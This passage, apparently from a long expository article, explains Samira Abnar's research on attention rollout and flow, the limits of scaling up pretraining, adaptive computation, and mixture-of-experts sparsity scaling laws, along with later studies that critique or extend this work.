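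Abnar and Zuidema had suggested adjusting attention weights with gradients, and in her thesis Abnar cited Chefer and colleagues as having explored the idea. Plain rollout is still useful for the narrower question of how information moves through the model, but there is less reason to use it to explain a particular decision. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it because it needs no gradients and its account of how information is routed is computed directly from the attention that produced the prediction.

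### Flow as a fair division of credit

Flow seemed for a time to have a theoretical advantage. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint payoff among players by averaging each player's contribution across every order in which the players could join. A player who never adds anything gets nothing, and two players who always add the same amount get equal shares. Computing the Shapley value exactly for a long text is usually impractical, because the number of possible groups of words doubles with each extra word.

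Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flow provides Shapley values with little computation, provided that all the players are in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow through the network. They also argued that raw attention and rollout can't be Shapley values. They acknowledged that their result is limited because total flow reflects the model's confidence, not whether its prediction is correct.

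The proof depends on words in the same layer not interfering with each other, but Metzger and colleagues gave a simple counterexample. Suppose two words can each send 0.5 to a position that can pass on only 0.5. Either word alone adds 0.5 to the flow, but if one is already sending 0.5, the other adds nothing. A fair division would give each word 0.25, but a maximum-flow algorithm may give all 0.5 to one of them.

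Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, further objected that a Shapley value has to be unique, but when all the words share one flow, there is often more than one best solution. In the two-word example, the first position in the top layer can send out 1.0 in total, and the words could receive 0.95 and 0.05, 0.65 and 0.35, or anything in between.

Both groups offered repairs. Metzger and colleagues compute a separate maximum flow for each word, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and define the payoff of a group as the sum of its members' flows. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht keep a single flow but add a penalty that steers it away from empty and full pipes, which leaves only one best solution. Each repair yields Shapley values, but the result is almost uninformative, because any list of fixed scores, including rollout's, qualifies when the payoff is defined as their sum. Metzger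 and colleagues called their proof trivial and relied on experiments to show that flow is useful. In her thesis, Abnar cited their paper and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's together as showing that flow can approximate Shapley values, without mentioning the disagreement.

### Later scores and uses

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also ran one of the broader comparisons, testing fourteen methods on five text-classification datasets. They masked the highest-scoring tokens, from 10% to 90% of the text, and measured the average fall in the probability of the model's original answer. A larger fall means the method found words that mattered more. Their version of flow includes the penalty, so it differs slightly from the 2020 method.

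| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow with penalty | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.399 | 0.355 | 0.411 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| Flow with penalty and gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

Rollout ranked last of the fourteen methods on every dataset except IMDB, the only one where it beat raw attention. Flow beat raw attention on the other four. These results support the 2020 paper's view that flow is more reliable than rollout, but not its broader finding that both improve on raw attention. Rollout's advantage evidently depends on the model and the task. Flow did best when its capacities combined attention weights with gradients, and that version scored highest of all the methods on every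 dataset except Yelp.

Biccari and colleagues compared rollout with a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values. The two methods shared between 50% and 78% of their six top-ranked measurements on average, depending on the model's depth, but their rankings of all 72 measurements were almost unrelated. The researchers therefore treat rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads information, not as an explanation of the prediction.

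Researchers still use rollout widely because it takes little compute and is easy to modify. *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains the output of models that generate text about images, includes it as a baseline but argues that it misses attention's direct influence on the prediction. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) adapts it to locate objects in video, giving more weight to heads that attend strongly to the image and changing how the scores are normalised.

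*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) goes further and uses rollout in training, fine-tuning image classifiers so that their rollout maps move closer to maps of human attention. This is a more demanding use of rollout than diagnosis, because a model could learn to produce a human-looking map while the parts of the network that rollout ignores work as before. Detecting this would require a test that changes the image, such as blank-out, because the map alone would not show it.

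## Studies of model size and computation at Google and Apple

Abnar's papers at Google and Apple include Long Range Arena, which compared more efficient transformers on long inputs, and papers on GIFT, a method for adapting models gradually to new data, and GAUDI, which generates three-dimensional scenes. Two larger studies examined what models gain from extra size and computation. The first found that better pretraining helps with other tasks only up to a limit, and the second looked for the best way to use a fixed amount of computation.

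### When better pretraining stops helping

In 2021 many researchers expected bigger models trained on more data to do better at almost everything. Simon Kornblith and colleagues had reported in 2019 that image models with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, also did better on other image tasks, and that the relationship was linear after they rescaled the accuracies. If that held in general, a laboratory could work on a single pretraining task and make progress on the others with little extra work.

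In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar and colleagues checked this by comparing upstream performance (how well a model does on its pretraining task) with downstream performance (how well it then does on other tasks). They collected results from 2,974 Vision Transformers, 1,593 MLP-Mixers (which combine image patches without attention) and 249 ResNets (convolutional networks). The models had ten million to ten billion parameters and were pretrained to classify images from either ImageNet-21k (14 million images) or JFT (303 million). For most downstream tests, the researchers froze the network and trained a simple classifier on top of it, using as few as one example per class.

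Other researchers had trained most of these models for their own purposes, and nobody had picked the settings with this analysis in mind. Training thousands of large models for one study would have cost too much. However, the paper acknowledges that the sample may be skewed, because people usually tune such models to do well on ImageNet.

On most tasks, downstream accuracy levelled off as upstream accuracy rose, often well below 100%. The paper describes the curve with

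downstream error = k × (upstream error)^α + e_IR

where k and α set its shape and e_IR is the error that would remain even if the model were perfect at its pretraining task. Take the made-up values k = 0.5, α = 2 and e_IR = 0.2. As upstream accuracy goes from 40% to 60%, 80% and 100%, downstream accuracy goes from 62% to 72%, 78% and 80%. The first 20 points upstream bring 10 points downstream, and the last 20 bring only 2.

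Abnar and her colleagues fitted this curve only to the best models at each level of upstream accuracy, so that large numbers of mediocre models wouldn't lower it. The curve then predicted the results of models with higher upstream accuracy about ten times more precisely.

The plateau must depend partly on how the pretraining data relate to the downstream task. The remaining error changed when the models were pretrained on a different dataset, and it fell when the classifier got more examples per class. Images too ambiguous for anyone to classify reliably could also cause a plateau, but they can't explain either change.

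The researchers also trained some models themselves, each time varying only the model's size (from about 9 million to 324 million parameters), the share of JFT it was trained on (from 2% to 100%) or the number of passes through the data. All three changes moved the results along the same curve. Size, data and training time therefore seemed to improve downstream accuracy mainly by raising upstream accuracy, which predicted downstream accuracy better than any of the three did.

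### Why accuracy levels off

To explain why accuracy levels off, Abnar and her colleagues started from the observation that a network's lower layers tend to pick up general features, such as edges and textures, while its upper layers pick up finer distinctions that suit the pretraining task. They trained classifiers on the output of each layer in turn. Higher layers worked better for ImageNet, which resembles the pretraining task. For aerial photographs of land use and microscope images of bowel tissue, two tasks on which accuracy levelled off early, an earlier layer worked better than the last one. On the tissue images, the better layer was 5 or 6. They concluded that accuracy levels off when pretraining hasn't supplied the fine-grained features that a task needs.

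This explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation. The tasks that levelled off early were also the ones that gained nothing from the top layers, but the experiment did not test whether adding the missing features would raise the plateau.

In a second experiment, Abnar and her colleagues changed how they trained a classifier's head, the final layer that turns the network's representation into a score for each class. Researchers discard the head when they move the network to a new task. Xiaohua Zhai and colleagues had noticed that a stronger penalty on large weights in the head made models worse at pretraining but better at other tasks. Abnar and her colleagues confirmed this for some tasks and found that slowing the head's learning had a similar effect. As the penalty increased, the head separated the classes less clearly and the layer below it separated them more clearly. The stronger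 penalty apparently moved information from the head into the layers that researchers keep.

The best penalty differed between tasks, so no single saved model was the best starting point for all of them. The paper recommended judging models on a broad range of tasks and investing in more diverse data as well as in scale.

Abnar and colleagues presented the study as a Spotlight paper at ICLR 2022, a leading machine learning conference. In one version of the abstract, they say it makes "a strong case against" the premise that scaling up can produce a model that works on every downstream task with only a few examples. Their evidence came from image classifiers of the time, all trained on labelled pictures, and they left language and unlabelled data to future work.

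Later evidence from language is mixed. Abnar's own 2025 study found that pretraining loss closely predicted performance on most of the language tasks tested. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies scoring as a different obstacle to prediction. On benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, each step in calculating the final score weakens its correlation with the computation used for pretraining. For example, accuracy records only whether the model ranked the right answer first, so a model can give that answer a much higher probability without scoring any higher.

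Neither result rules out a plateau. But if the plateau depends on how well the pretraining data matches the task, it should matter less for today's general-purpose models than it did for the classifiers of 2021, because the newer models learn from much broader data.

### Matching computation to difficulty

An ordinary transformer puts every input through the same number of layers, however easy the input is. In *Adaptivity and Modularity for Efficient Generalization Over Task Complexity*, Abnar, Saremi and colleagues (2023) looked for a design that adjusts the amount of computation to the difficulty of the input. Their test builds on pointer value retrieval, in which one part of the input indicates where to find the answer. It varies how many steps the model must carry out in sequence, and standard transformers had difficulty with it. Their alternative, Hyper-UT, combines the Universal Transformer,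 which can apply its layer a varying number of times, with a hypernetwork, which generates parameters for another network. The two features complemented each other on the new test. On a standard image-recognition task, Hyper-UT matched a Vision Transformer while using over 70% less computation on average, because it effectively used fewer layers.

### Parameters without computation

In most transformers, every token uses every parameter, so a larger model needs more computation per token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer contains parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts therefore makes the model larger but barely changes the computation per token, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

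*Parameters vs FLOPs*, the study that Abnar and colleagues published at Apple in 2025, asked how best to trade one against the other. It defines sparsity as the fraction of experts that a token does not use:

S = (E − K) / E

where E is the number of experts and K the number in use. With 2 of 8 experts in use, S is 6/8, or 0.75. With 2 of 64, it is 62/64, or about 0.97. A dense model, which uses everything, has a sparsity of zero.

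Sparsity affects how much text a model can learn from. The computation needed for training is roughly

C = 6 × Nₐ × D

where Nₐ is the number of active parameters (those that a token uses), D is the number of training tokens, and the 6 covers the operations per parameter in running the model and then correcting it. With a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs, a model with a billion active parameters can train on about 17 billion tokens. With 250 million active parameters, it can train on about 67 billion.

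The researchers trained models at seven levels of sparsity, from 0 to 98%, with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs. For each budget, they fitted a surface that gives pretraining loss (the model's error in predicting text) for each combination of total size and sparsity. The lowest point on the surface is the best model for that budget. The formula for the surface is quadratic in log N and −log(1 − S), where N is the total number of parameters and S is the sparsity, with extra terms that let the effect of sparsity depend on size. The logarithm of 1 − S is suitable because going from 90% to 95% sparsity halves the share of active experts, just as going from 80% to 90% does.

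When total size was free to vary, sparser models reached a lower loss for the same training budget, and the best of them had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. This held at every budget, and separate curves for each level of sparsity gave the same result.

If a model's total size is fixed, for example by the available memory, there is a best level of sparsity, and it rises with size. A small model with few active experts does too little computation on each token, while a large dense model uses up the compute budget before it has trained on enough text. For models with up to about 500 million parameters, the best sparsity was zero at most compute budgets.

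The paper is inconsistent about how the best sparsity changes when the compute budget grows and total model size stays fixed. It falls in the main analysis and appendix but rises in the closing summary. The fall is almost certainly correct, since a larger budget lets even a dense model train on plenty of text.

### The loss formula

Abnar and her colleagues also condensed their results into a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from total size, data and sparsity:

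L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

The first two terms come from earlier laws for dense models and shrink as the model gets more parameters and more text. The third depends on sparsity alone. The fourth is a penalty for sparsity that gets smaller as the model grows, reflecting the finding that sparsity harms large models less. The last term, e, is a constant.

The table applies the paper's fitted values to a model with a billion total parameters and a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs. For simplicity, it assumes that active parameters fall in proportion to active experts. They actually fall by less, because every token still uses the attention layers.

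| Term | Dense | 2 of 16 experts | 2 of 64 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Training tokens | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Sparsity | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Sparsity and size together | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| Constant | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Predicted loss | 2.60 | 2.44 | 2.50 |

Moving from a dense model to one that uses 2 of 16 experts helps because the model can train on eight times as much text. Moving to 2 of 64 quadruples the amount of text, but the fourth term then grows faster than the others shrink.

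These figures are a rough guide, since the researchers fitted the formula to models of the best size for their budget rather than one fixed size. They left out the sparsest models, at 98% sparsity, to test the formula. It explained 99% of the variation in loss among the models used for fitting but only 68% among those left out, so its predictions for very sparse models are less reliable.

### Reading comprehension and longer answers

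Low pretraining loss is useful only if it leads to good performance on other tasks, the subject of the 2021 study. Among the Apple models, those with equal pretraining loss did about equally well on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, whatever their sparsity. On reading comprehension, where the model answers questions about a passage, denser models did slightly better than sparser ones with the same loss.

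Abnar and her colleagues suggested that sparser models may do worse here because they use less computation per token when answering, but said this needed further analysis. They also warned that the scale of their experiments may have affected the downstream results, and that the gap might shrink with more training compute. The comparison is between models with equal loss. With the same training compute, a sparser model reaches a lower loss, which could make up for the difference.

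Chain-of-thought prompting gives a model more computation per question by getting it to write out its reasoning before answering. An appendix reports a test of this with existing Qwen1.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, which another model had rewritten at different lengths, from about 5 to 100 words. Longer examples led to longer answers, and accuracy rose roughly in line with length. It rose from 20% to 70% for the dense model with 14 billion parameters, but only from 1% to 5% for the one with half a billion.

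The single MoE model in the test gained more accuracy per extra word than the trend for dense models with the same number of active parameters predicts. The paper concludes that MoE models benefit more from this kind of extra computation, but one model is weak evidence for that. The model also had more total parameters than the dense models it was matched with, which may have helped. Because the test used mathematics, it doesn't show that longer answers would close the gap in reading comprehension.

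### Later laws and real clusters

Eight months later, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) proposed a more detailed formula in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*. The team, mostly at the Chinese company Tencent, ran 446 experiments and added two factors, the number of experts in use and the proportion of those that are shared, meaning that every token uses them. Their formula had an average error of 0.0059, compared with 0.0152 and 0.0179 for two earlier laws, including Apple's, that they refitted to the same data. Some of that advantage was inevitable, because the experiments varied features that Apple's formula doesn't include. But the new formula also remained accurate on models larger than those used to fit it, with up to 9 billion parameters.

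Both studies found that larger models should be sparser. Ignoring cost, Zhao and colleagues put the ideal share of active parameters at about 43% for a model with 20 billion parameters and 20% for one with a trillion. Taking cost into account, they recommended 5% to 9%. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, is sparser still, with about 3% active.

Apple's analysis counted only FLOPs and, as the paper acknowledged, ignored the memory needed to store many experts and the communication between the chips that hold them. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), at Amazon, studied these factors in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. They first fitted Apple's formula to their own models, with sparsity redefined as the fraction of inactive parameters. They found the same trends as Apple had, with the best total size rising and both the best active size and the loss falling as sparsity increases.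 Within the range they tested, the sparsest model was always best for a given number of FLOPs.

They were less able to confirm what the individual terms mean. In their own extended formula, they could use the data to determine only two of the eleven fitted numbers separately, and the exponent λ was positive, whereas Apple's was negative. The third term therefore rises with sparsity in one formula and falls in the other. Both formulas can still predict loss well because the other terms compensate, but neither shows the effect of sparsity alone.

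Sarkar and colleagues mainly argue that companies pay for hours on a cluster, and that very sparse models waste more of those hours on communication and waiting. Using a model of the hardware, they estimated that on 512 chips the sparsest design needed 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the densest. For a small cluster running for five days, the best sparsity was no longer the highest available, and choosing it lowered the predicted loss by 0.031.

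They also trained four of the designs, the largest with 250 billion parameters. As predicted, one of the two leading models did better when compared by FLOPs and the other when compared by hardware time, although the gap in FLOPs was small by the end. The model that did better on hardware time was slightly sparser, but the other divided its experts more finely, which added communication overhead.

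Accounting for hardware therefore changes which design is best more than it weakens the case for sparsity. In Sarkar and colleagues' simulations of larger clusters and training periods, the best models still left 91.5% to 96.3% of their parameters inactive for each token.
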